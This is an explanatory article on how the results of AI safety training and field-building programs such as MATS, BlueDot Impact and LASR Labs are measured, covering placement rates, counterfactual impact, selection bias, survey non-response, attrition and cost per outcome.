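# Measuring the outcomes of AI safety field-building and training programs

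## What the programs do and what measuring their effect means

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A field-building program, such as a student group, course, bootcamp, fellowship or advising service, tries to bring people into that work or prepare them for it. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours, which runs one of these programs, gives them much of the credit for that growth. How much credit they deserve depends on what their alumni would have done otherwise. That is hard to find out because applicants already care about the subject and most programs admit the most promising of them.

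### From reading group to fellowship

Many newcomers start with a group at their university, which typically runs weekly discussions and sends its members on to other programs. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) gives the example of Adam Kaufman, who joined a reading group run by Harvard students, met the head of the research organisation Redwood Research at one of the group's retreats, and then did a fellowship at Redwood, where he still works. An organisation called Kairos advises and funds such groups.

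Introductory courses serve a similar purpose for people with no group nearby. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, and more than 10,000 people have taken its courses, according to its *About us* page. Most people begin with its *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour online course taken over five days or five weeks. Each of the five units includes three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion with about eight participants and a facilitator.

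Bootcamps run for fewer weeks and are much more intense. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people, with a technical track and a governance track, and pays for everything except travel. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering in person for four to five weeks; the first week is an optional review of neural networks.

Part-time projects let people try AI safety research without leaving a job or a degree. AI Safety Camp organises participants into project teams. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs people remotely with experienced mentors for three months and offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round.

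Full-time fellowships come closest to employment. The best known is MATS, whose winter 2027 round lasts 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month and also provides housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. ERA and GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) run fellowships too. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which traces more than 600 alumni, lists all three among nine "late-stage" programs that could lead straight into a job.

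Career advisers at 80,000 Hours talk one-on-one with people at whatever stage they have reached and introduce them to others in the field. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that a call in his second year of university had persuaded him to stop looking for certainty about an AI safety career and start gathering information about one.

Some people take part in more than one of these programs. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course, ARENA lists MATS fellows among its alumni, and Clay found that over 10% of fellows went on to do another fellowship. Three or four programs can therefore each accurately count the same person's job in their figures.

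Participants mostly pay nothing, so philanthropy funds the programs, with most of the money coming from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its capacity-building team, where Bergal works, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, as well as conferences and shared offices that don't train people directly. Some grants are much smaller, such as the roughly $140,000 for bootcamps recorded in Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025).

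### Counterfactual impact and selection bias

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This is a placement rate, the share of alumni who, at a stated time, hold a job that counts as AI safety work. Estimating the effect of MATS also requires knowing the share of those same people who would hold such jobs if MATS had turned them down.

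Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Statisticians define it precisely with potential outcomes, which assign two values to each applicant. Y₁ is 1 if the applicant would enter the field after being admitted, and 0 if not. Y₀ is 1 if the applicant would enter after being rejected, and 0 if not. The program's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. It equals 1 for someone who would enter only if admitted, 0 for someone whose outcome would be the same either way, and −1 for someone who would enter only if rejected. Nobody can observe both values for one person, because each applicant is either admitted or rejected.

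Averages over groups get part of the way. Let A stand for the accepted applicants, R for the rejected ones, and E for an average within a group. An evaluator who tracks down everyone can observe E(Y₁ | A), the entry rate of the accepted, and E(Y₀ | R), the entry rate of the rejected. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract E(Y₀ | A), the rate at which the accepted would have entered anyway:

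E(Y₁ | A) − E(Y₀ | R) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | A) + { E(Y₀ | A) − E(Y₀ | R) }

The raw gap equals the treatment effect on the people accepted plus selection bias. Selection bias, the term in braces, is the difference that existed between the two groups before the program had any effect.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of accepted applicants and 50% of rejected applicants enter the field, and that 65% of the accepted applicants would have entered without the program. The gap between the groups is 30 percentage points, of which 80 − 65 = 15 points are the program's effect and 65 − 50 = 15 points are selection bias. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore give twice the true effect, and crediting the program with the whole 80% would give more than five times the true effect.

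A program's records could supply only the 80 and the 50, not the 65. The program's effect would be the whole gap if the missing figure were 50, but there would be no net effect on entry if it were 80. Without further assumptions, the figure could be anything from 0 to 100, so the effect could be anywhere from +80 to −20 points. Alumni surveys and comparisons with narrowly rejected applicants are both attempts to estimate the missing figure.

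When no one has estimated a program's effect, people assume a figure. 80,000 Hours notes that nearly 1,000 people who have taken BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles, and reasons that even if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, that amounts to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so assuming 2% would give nearly 20 careers.

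Selection bias usually makes a program look more effective than it is, because the qualities that get applicants admitted also help them get jobs. At MATS, mentors rank the applicants they want after a series of assessments, and many of those applicants would presumably do well elsewhere. But a program that deliberately admitted people with no other route into the field could have a bias near zero, or even a negative one, in which case its placement rate would understate its effect.

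"Without the program" can also mean two things. For a funder deciding on one grant, it means a world where that program disappears and all the others carry on, so a person MATS rejects may still get into ARENA or SPAR. For a funder asking whether the whole pipeline was worth building, it means a world with none of the programs. The two effects can differ a great deal. For example, if any one of four programs would have been enough to bring a person into the field, the field loses that person only if all four disappear.

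### Entry, acceleration and better work

Recording only whether a person entered the field can hide which of three effects the program had. Without the program, the person might never have entered, might have entered later, or might have entered at the same time but done worse work. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) separates new entry from faster entry and points out that they need different evidence, which a placement percentage does not supply.

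Bergal's interviews include examples resembling each of the three effects. Kaufman thinks he probably would not have seriously considered the career without being around the Harvard group. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research on a grant when he joined MATS, so a count of entrants would not include him among the people MATS brought into the field. Yet he says that Apollo Research, which he founded afterwards, would not exist without MATS. Bergal chose these people to make a case for the work, and they are judging how the programs affected their own lives, so their stories show only that the three effects are distinct.

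How much the distinction matters depends on how long the work has to pay off. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person who enters now will work for ten years. Bringing in someone who would never have come adds ten years of work. Bringing in someone six months early adds half a year, a twentieth as much. Making someone 20% more productive from the start adds the equivalent of two years. If the work can make a difference for only three more years, these contributions fall to 3, 0.5 and 0.6 years, and acceleration is worth a sixth of a new entrant. Thomas-Walters and Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, disagree roughly along these lines. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, and he replied to her that the main goal of MATS is to speed talented people into the field. Given his view of the time available, acceleration is reasonable to fund, but evaluations still need to measure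 it as acceleration rather than count the people it speeds up as new entrants.

The result of a simple count also depends on when the evaluator takes it. If alumni start work six months after applying but would otherwise have started after 24, an evaluator who checks at 18 months will conclude that the program created all of those careers, and one who checks at 36 months will conclude that it created none. Both counts are accurate, but a count at a single date cannot distinguish people who would have started later from people who would never have started. Evaluators can solve this by recording when people start work, in both the alumni and comparison groups.

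### Whether someone else would have taken the job

A program can change an alumnus's career without growing the field, because the alumnus may take a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. This is called displacement. Thomas-Walters gives the example of a fellow who gets a research job at an organisation other than the one that ran the fellowship. Even if the fellow would never have applied without the fellowship, the employer might have hired someone equally good.

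In the invented example, the program accepted 100 applicants and caused 15 careers. If in ten of those cases the employer passed over someone just as able, who then left for other work, the field has gained five people. Displacement can also bias the comparison between groups, because the formula above assumes that one applicant's outcome does not depend on who else gets in. If alumni take jobs that rejected applicants would have had, the program lowers the rejected group's 50% rate, and the gap widens without adding anyone to the field.

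How often displacement happens depends on how much better the best candidate for a job is than the next. 80,000 Hours argues that the gap is often large, because some jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction have what the employer wants. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argues the opposite, saying that employers choose one person from 300 to 500 and leave many similarly capable ones to drift into other fields. Both could be right about different jobs. Thomas-Walters cites a review in which Weronika Żurek finds shortages of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The field had little more than a thousand full-time staff a year earlier. If the estimate is roughly right, displacement should be worst in junior research, which is what most of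 the fellowships train people for.

Settling this question requires asking employers, which hardly anyone does. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

### What the programs have published

In September 2026, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who came to AI safety from outside the field, published an audit of 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and ERA. She used AI to search for what each program had released about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

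| What the program has made public | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

The zero in the top row matters most. In terms of the invented example, these programs publish at best the equivalent of the 80. None has published the equivalent of the 50, and anything they report about the 65 comes from asking their own participants. The missing response rates make even the 80 doubtful, since alumni with good news may be more likely to answer a survey. Separately, a program that decides afterwards what counts as an AI safety job can usually find a definition that makes its results look good. Fixing outcome measures in advance would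 guard against this.

Thomas-Walters says that all 17 programs score applicants numerically, keep their contact details and turn away a large majority of them. She proposes using those records to follow the people who narrowly missed admission, as a comparison group.

Her counts cover only published evidence, and Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS that it never released. The 17 entries are also not fully independent, because SPAR and the Pathfinder Fellowship both belong to Kairos, which has its own entry. The list leaves out GovAI, the advising service at 80,000 Hours and ML4Good.

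ML4Good answered anyway, and said the audit had nudged it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to alumni who did not reply, a full cost per outcome, and caveats about the method. ML4Good had set its outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before the camps. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

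## Records of where alumni work and how long they stay

Calculating a placement rate requires finding out what each past participant does now and deciding whether it counts as AI safety work. Programs often email their alumni a survey. An evaluator can instead look people up on LinkedIn, personal websites and publication lists. This doesn't depend on replies, but it finds only what people have chosen to post. Staff at a small program may already know where its alumni went, although they are more likely to have kept in touch with people who stayed in the field.

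In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up.

Whichever method they use, evaluators have to decide which jobs count, which alumni to include, when to check, and what to do about people they can't trace. Published rates differ partly because programs make these decisions differently.

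### Which jobs count

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This includes 49% who were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. AI control is research on using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Respondents classified themselves, and independent research can mean a year of grant-funded work that produces a series of papers or a few months of unpaid work between job applications.

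A funder who wants to know how many alumni hold jobs at safety organisations should start from the 49%, though that figure includes interns. The descriptions of current work that MATS presented as representative vary widely. One person was co-founding a company with an AI safety product. Another was still a participant in other organisations' programs, working on a project at AI Safety Camp and having just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. A third was a postdoc in another subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

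The choice of definition matters even more soon after a program ends. Between April and July 2024, 36 MATS fellows continued their research after the main program. About five months later, MATS followed up 18 of them and found that 11 (61%) were working full time on AI safety. Only one was at a technical safety organisation, while six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, and three had not found employment. Elsewhere, the same retrospective puts about 17% at "established orgs", which would be three people. The rate for this group could therefore be 61% or 6%, depending on whether the evaluator counts all full-time work on AI safety or only jobs at organisations devoted to it.

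Neither definition is wrong, since research done during a PhD can be as useful as research at a nonprofit. But independent work usually lasts only as long as its grant, so a program that places many people in independent research should expect more of its alumni to have left a year or two later.

### Which alumni, and when

The most widely repeated MATS figure comes from a 2025 recruitment post, in which MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Leaving out the newest graduates is reasonable, since people need time to find work and may still be at MATS. In the latest round, 75 of the 98 researchers were continuing into a six-month extension, so an evaluator who checked on them a few months after the main program would have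 found most of them still doing AI safety research at MATS.

When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said that "about 80% of alumni" worked directly in AI safety or security, and no longer limited the claim to those who had graduated before 2025. In another 2026 notice, sent to a research mailing list, MATS gave the same 80% but again limited it to pre-2025 graduates. On its website, MATS gives a figure of 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026.

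The lower figure could reflect recent graduates who have yet to enter the field. For example, if 2025 graduates made up a third of the larger group and 65% of them were in the field, compared with 80% of earlier graduates, the overall rate would be exactly 75%, and it might rise as the recent graduates caught up. Some of the earlier alumni may also have left. Measuring the rate for each year's graduates at a fixed time after they finished would distinguish between these explanations. The 80% figure stayed the same between 2025 and 2026 either because late arrivals replaced the people who left or because MATS hadn't counted again. Kidd said in 2026 that an updated analysis was coming.

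Programs can also count all alumni who have ever entered the field, instead of only those who work in it now. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, a 13-week program in which teams of three or four write a research paper, reports that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work" in AI safety or security. Talos Network, which trains people for careers in European AI policy, reports that 58 of 83 alumni "successfully transitioned" to relevant roles. Both figures could include someone who took such a job in 2023 and left it in 2024, so they can't be used to measure retention.

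The Talos fellowship itself includes work in the field, which further complicates its count of fellows who move into relevant roles. Talos Network wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that fellows complete eight weeks of training and a week in Brussels, then spend four to six months on a placement at a think tank or another organisation that works on AI policy. Unless the count excludes those placements, a fellow can qualify just by completing the program.

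### Three headline rates

| Program | Published rate | Where it appeared | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts | How many alumni, how LASR traced them, and how many are still there |
| Talos Network | 70% (58 of 83) moved to roles "directly contributing" to AI policy and safety | An appeal for donations | Which roles qualify, whether placements count, and how many alumni still hold such roles |
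| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot's own claims, as Thomas-Walters quotes them in her audit | What an impactful role is, who counts as a graduate, and how BlueDot found out |

Talos gives its numerator and denominator, so readers can see that one alumnus more or less would change the rate by about a percentage point. LASR doesn't give these counts, and it quoted the same 90% when advertising its summer 2026 and winter 2027 rounds. With small cohorts, the rate could well have stayed the same, but without the counts readers can't tell whether LASR updated the figure between the two posts. It is also unclear whether the 90% includes the alumni LASR mentions who are doing AI safety research in PhD programs.

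BlueDot's 25% figure is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' count of nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles, which is less than 10% of everyone who has taken a BlueDot course. The figures could both be right if "impactful roles" include jobs outside AI safety, or if "graduates" are a much smaller group than everyone who has taken a course. It would be wrong to conclude from the 25% figure that a quarter of all participants start AI safety careers within six months.

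The table also does not show that LASR is more than three times as effective as BlueDot, because the two programs take different people. LASR looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year and selects them with a skills assessment and an interview, while BlueDot's main course is meant for beginners. None of the three published rates subtracts people who were already working in the field when they enrolled, although BlueDot did make that comparison for its 2022 participants.

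### Alumni who don't reply

More than half of the alumni who were sent the MATS survey did not answer it. An evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of surveyed alumni who work in the field, without assuming anything about the non-respondents. Let r be the response rate and p the share of respondents who work in the field. The share is r × p if none of the non-respondents work in the field, and r × p + (1 − r) if all of them do.

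The MATS survey had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were working on alignment. The survey doesn't show how many of the other 85 alumni were, so the true rate was somewhere between 36% and 90%. If the evaluator counts only the 49% of respondents who were employed or interning, the range is about 22% to 76%.

The distance between the bounds is 1 − r, or 54 percentage points here. A larger program with the same response rate would have bounds just as far apart, so only finding more of the missing people would narrow the gap.

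Neither extreme is likely. If half of the non-respondents were in the field, the overall rate would be 63%, still a high share for a program then less than three years old. People who had given up on AI safety probably had less reason to fill in a form about it, but some of those who stayed were presumably too busy. The respondents may have been fairly typical. MATS later gave a figure of 80% for its pre-2025 graduates, and for the overall rate in the 2024 survey to have been that high, about 82% of the non-respondents would have had to be in the field. So if MATS obtained the later figure by tracing everyone, as it had said it would, non-respondents were about as likely to be in the field as respondents. However, the recruitment post that gives the 80% figure doesn't explain the method, and the figure also includes later cohorts.

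MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. An unsigned analysis of MATS data breaks down the answers of 106 of them by cohort. According to the analysis, the survey was opt-in and drew mainly engaged and successful alumni, so the results should be read as an upper bound. Even as an upper bound, the employer columns in its table are not good evidence of where MATS alumni work. The percentages work out to about 101 of the 106 at AI safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In the most recent cohort, 17 of 18 respondents are in the first category and all 18 are in the second, so 17 are in both. The text below the table gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50% to somewhat over 80%. Anyone at a lab that does safety research may have been counted in both categories, or there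 may be an error in the code.

The same table shows how easily the effects of non-response and the passage of time can be confused. By December 2024, MATS had followed up 18 fellows from its 2024 extension, and one of them worked at a technical safety organisation. In the 2025 survey, all four respondents from that extension did, if the column is right. Some of the 36 fellows had probably found jobs in the meantime, but it may also be that hardly anyone without a job replied.

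### What LinkedIn shows about nine fellowships

Looking people up avoids the problem of non-response but misses anyone whose fellowship isn't recorded online. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles that listed a current or past fellowship at one of nine programs. His 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows that MATS reported in its post for summer 2026. This method would miss people who left the field and removed the fellowship from their profile, and researchers who don't use LinkedIn.

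Clay's page is undated. Thomas-Walters dates it to January 2024, but that looks too early, because MATS had only about 157 alumni from programs completed by the end of 2023. Clay's count fits 2025 or later much better.

Clay estimated that roughly 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract people's jobs, then judged himself whether each one qualified. When a reader asked how he had defined AI safety work, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He calls the result directional. He found it encouraging that his estimate was close to MATS's own figure of 80%, but MATS fellows make up a third of his sample, so the two figures are only partly independent.

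The figures on repeat fellowships are firmer, because a fellowship is easier to recognise on a profile than a safety job. The four largest programs for which Clay found a clear pattern or a large sample compare as follows:

| Program | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
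| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

Clay highlights that 20.2% of ERA fellows did another program afterwards and that 32.3% of Talos fellows did one before or after, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Counting only later programs, ERA and Talos fellows were almost equally likely to do another fellowship. ERA stands out because twice as many of its fellows did another program afterwards as had done one before, which suggests that people use it as an early step. MATS has the opposite pattern and seems to be a late step.

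These shares are probably too low, because the dataset includes current participants, who have had no chance to do another fellowship yet. Clay also points out that people are less likely to list their less competitive programs, so the "before" column is probably missing more programs than the "after" column.

He considers it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows go on to another program. A reader replied that a fellowship funds a career change and provides advice from a mentor, and that some people need six months of this while others need three. Both views are consistent with the data. Choosing between them would require knowing what the 72 people did after their next fellowship, especially how many found a lasting job.

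### From a placement to years of work

A placement is worth more if it lasts. Attrition is the share of people in the field who leave it each year. Suppose that a share p of a program's alumni enter the field, that a share a of those remaining leave at the end of each year, and that the work can make a difference for T years. The expected number of years worked per alumnus is then

p × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(T − 1)] = p × [1 − (1 − a)^T] / a

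In an invented example, one program places 80% of its alumni and then loses 20% of them a year, while a second places 50% and loses 5% a year. Over ten years, the second program yields more work per alumnus despite its much lower placement rate, about 4.0 years (0.5 × 8.03) compared with 3.6 (0.8 × 4.46). If only the next three years matter, the first program yields more, about 2.0 years compared with 1.4. Someone who expects human-level AI very soon, as Kidd does, can therefore reasonably care less about attrition.

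These totals include work that alumni would have done anyway. In the earlier example, where the program raised entry from 65% to 80%, its effect over ten years is 0.15 × 4.46, or about 0.67 years per alumnus, if everyone leaves at 20% a year. But the 15 people in every hundred who needed the program to enter the field may be less committed than the 65 who didn't. If those 15 leave at 40% a year, the effect falls to 0.37 years. The overall attrition rate would change little, because most of the alumni who entered the field would have done so anyway.

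No program has published the attrition rate of its alumni, but the MATS figures allow a rough upper bound. If all alumni entered the field right after graduating, and 80% were in it when counted an average of two years later, net attrition was about 11% a year, because 0.89² is about 0.8. If fewer entered at the start, the rate was lower. The bound depends on the accuracy of the 80% figure, and because it is a net rate, it misses departures offset by alumni who found their first safety job late.

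A better estimate would follow the same people over time. Clay says his dataset could be used to measure retention one, two and three years after a fellowship. LinkedIn profiles usually show when each job began and ended, so an evaluator could reconstruct the past few years of alumni's work histories without waiting for new data. Kairos is also building a shared database, with participants' consent, which could make later follow-up easier.

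Longer records exist for effective altruism, the movement to do good as efficiently as possible, through which many of the field's early researchers came to AI safety. But these records are a poor guide to how long people stay in AI safety work. Studies of drop-out from effective altruism have mostly looked at whether people still donate, answer the community's surveys or take part in it. An AI safety researcher can stop doing all of those things and keep the same job, and a committed effective altruist can move from AI safety to global health. Paid work also gives people a reason to stay that a voluntary commitment doesn't, while even committed people may have to leave the field when a grant runs out. The studies are useful mainly as a reason to expect some attrition and to measure it over years rather than months.

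### Alumni who leave or change sides

MATS's findings about its extension fellows suggest that some people leave because they can't find a suitable job, not because they have lost interest. Almost all of the 16 fellows who completed an exit survey hoped to join an existing safety organisation, as their first or second choice. Five months later, MATS could find no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so. One had joined a lab in a technical role outside safety. MATS considered the three unemployed fellows a partial failure on its part, and blamed a lack of backup plans, gaps in skills or experience, and the difficulty of moving from a supervised program to industry. It planned more career coaching and earlier attention to fellows at risk, such as those with visa problems.

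Short-term funding can wear people down even when it continues. One MATS alum wrote in the 2024 survey that they had been applying for AI safety positions for years, found short grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that their work would make a difference. Another said the experience had left them feeling that they didn't belong in the field. A few comments can't show how common this is, and people who had already left the field were probably the least likely to comment.

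Some alumni go on to work on capabilities, making AI systems more powerful. Many people in AI safety regard this as worse than leaving the field, since it could make the danger arrive sooner. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was doing capabilities work. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people it had listed were outside the surveyed cohorts and two others had replied after the data were collected. Including the two late replies would have given three of 74, or 4.1%.

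The three cases also show that the category is blurred. One of the alumni who selected capabilities gave a job description that began with "Alignment and pretraining", and some people on labs' safety teams ticked both boxes.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, so the job MATS quotes there combined the two kinds of work.

Later figures are less favourable. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. Not all of them would be doing capabilities research, since labs also employ people in policy, security and operations. MATS staff have since put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among their alumni at about 8 to 1, citing career data collected over time. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies about 10% work in capabilities. In the 2024 survey,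 the ratio among alumni with jobs was about 35 to 1. Alumni may have moved to the labs since then, or those already there may not have answered the survey.

Whether 8 to 1 is a good ratio depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. The MATS staff member who gave the ratio thinks one additional safety researcher offsets perhaps 100 additional capabilities researchers, or at least 10, because so few people work on safety. On that view, even 1 to 1 would be excellent. A critic in the same discussion objected that research that makes today's systems more reliable may speed up capabilities without solving the problems of much more powerful systems. If so, some of the people counted as safety researchers also contribute to the harm.

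The ratio also doesn't account for what alumni would have done without MATS. One reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* pointed out that fellowships could, on balance, be moving people either toward frontier labs or away from them. If a program admits engineers who were already heading to a frontier lab and 10% of them end up at one, it may have kept many of the others away.

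## Conversion counts from introductory courses and university groups

Placement rates suit fellowships, whose alumni usually look for jobs as soon as they finish. Many people in an introductory course or a student group are years away from a job, or haven't decided whether they want one, so organisers tend to count how many move from one stage to the next. A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a later one. The stages form a funnel, which typically runs from the people a program reaches to applicants, participants, finishers, people who take a further step such as a fellowship, and people who work in the field.

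### How the stages multiply

If everyone goes through the stages in order, the number who reach the last one is

N × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

where N is the number of people reached and each c is the conversion rate from one stage to the next.

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot's LinkedIn advertising cost £7.54 per thousand views, £1.67 per click, £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted applicant. These costs imply that about 0.45% of views led to a click, 2.2% of clicks led to an application, and BlueDot accepted a third of these applicants. Each accepted applicant therefore took about 30,000 views, 136 clicks and three applications.

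Doubling any one conversion rate doubles the final number only if the other rates stay the same, and they often don't. BlueDot paid £0.20 per click on Twitter, about an eighth of the LinkedIn price, but so few of the people who clicked applied that each accepted applicant cost £345.30. Reddit clicks cost the least, at £0.17, so BlueDot would have chosen Reddit if it had judged its advertising by the price of a click, but it accepted none of the people who applied through Reddit.

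### People who skip stages

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, a student group, has published figures for most stages of its conversion funnel in the 2025–26 academic year. Its "fellowships" are introductory discussion courses, some technical and some on policy.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications to the introductory fellowships | 359 |
| Accepted | about 169 |
| Still attending at the end (estimate) | about 100 |
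| Active members | 50 to 100 |
| Placed in paid fellowships or full-time roles | more than 15 |

The estimate in the third row assumes that everyone who was accepted attended at first. By the end, technical cohorts had shrunk to about half their starting size and policy cohorts to about 85%.

Dividing 15 by 169 gives 9%, but this isn't a conversion rate, because the two numbers count different groups of people. The successes the group highlights include Parv, now chief of staff at the AI evaluator METR, and Glenn. Parv was already helping to lead the group the previous year, and had become an organiser within about a week of having dinner with one. Glenn first met the organisers to talk about his own research. The group doesn't say how many of the people it placed had taken its fellowship. Including those who hadn't makes the rate too high, while leaving out this year's fellows who will find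 jobs later makes it too low.

Even if most of a group's engaged members are former fellows, the fellowship may not have caused their engagement. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimate that over 90% of their group's organisers and engaged members were once fellows, but that under 20% of fellows become engaged members. For example, if 18 of 100 fellows become engaged and two other people join without taking the fellowship, 90% of engaged members are former fellows and 18% of fellows are engaged. The first percentage makes the fellowship look essential, but it may just be where interested students sign up. The group says that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. The same caution applies to surveys that ask people in the field whether a university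 group helped them get there.

### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) gives the most detailed conversion count for an introductory course. BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people it had accepted from 450 applications two years earlier. Staff estimated from application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they applied. In 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched their profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They found 123 people doing such work roughly full time, 105 more than at the start. BlueDot reports this share as 37%, but 123 is 36% of 342.

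In 2022, BlueDot didn't know who had attended each session or done the reading, so its denominator is the number of places offered rather than the number of people who took part or finished. The 123 could include people who accepted a place and stopped coming after a week.

However, BlueDot went further than most programs in asking which of these careers depended on the course. Twenty of the 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied; they either planned a different career or had no plan. After comparing their original plans with what they had done since, and reading their survey answers, staff believed that most of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find useful roles sooner and do better work in them.

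The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. The cost per person in the field depends on which people are counted.

| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in the field in 2024 | 123 | about £1,200 |
| The increase since the course began | 105 | about £1,400 |
| Those with no earlier interest in an AI safety career | 20 | about £7,500 |

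The first figure gives the course credit for 18 people who were already in the field, and the second gives it credit for everyone who entered later. The third comes closest to counterfactual impact, but staff credited the course with only "most" of those 20 people, and BlueDot's conclusion claims all 20. "Most" could be as few as 11, which would raise the cost to about £13,700 each. The third figure could also overstate the cost, because many people who want a career in AI safety never get one, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. If a tenth of the 85 needed it, adding them to the 20 would lower the cost to about £5,300 each.

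Even £13,700 would be cheap, since MATS pays each fellow a stipend of roughly that much for 12 weeks. But some of these alumni probably attended other programs before finding work, and the £440 doesn't include what those programs spent on them.

### Before and after in a growing field

Subtracting 18 from 123 measures the course's effect only if the number would have stayed at 18 without it. The field was growing, and BlueDot says its graduates had far more opportunities by 2024. People also tend to take an introductory course when they are already considering a career change, so the first count was taken just before a move that many had planned. Any who were students in 2022 were unlikely to have a full-time job then, and many would have graduated by 2024.

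Let b be the share in the field before the course, a the share afterwards, and g the rise that would have happened anyway. The effect is then

(a − b) − g

For the 2022 cohort, a − b is about 31 percentage points. If g were 15 points, about 51 of the 105 would have entered anyway, leaving 54 extra people at about £2,800 each. BlueDot's claim that 20 people needed the course implies that g was about 25 points. That is a large rise for staff to infer from application forms and survey answers, and nobody has checked it against people who didn't take the course. The 108 applicants who received no offer would be an obvious first comparison group, since BlueDot had the same information about their plans.

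Part of the increase may also come from how BlueDot counted. Staff judged the starting point mainly from applications and the end point from a survey and a web search, and a looser standard the second time would inflate the rise. 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had little more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025, so BlueDot's total of 123 would account for about a tenth of them. That's possible, but BlueDot may have counted work that 80,000 Hours did not. In a later post about recruiting founders, BlueDot put the size of the field at about 2,000.

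### What BlueDot measured in later courses

Jones, then BlueDot's technical AI specialist, didn't try to estimate the impact of the June 2024 course when he reviewed it. He explained that it would be very hard to know how much good graduates were doing and how much of it was due to BlueDot. He added that even perfect information would come slowly, because many people need further training before they can contribute much. BlueDot revised its course every few months and needed faster feedback, so it used proxies, including the number of people accepted, ratings of the reading, attendance, participants' understanding, and the number and quality of final projects.

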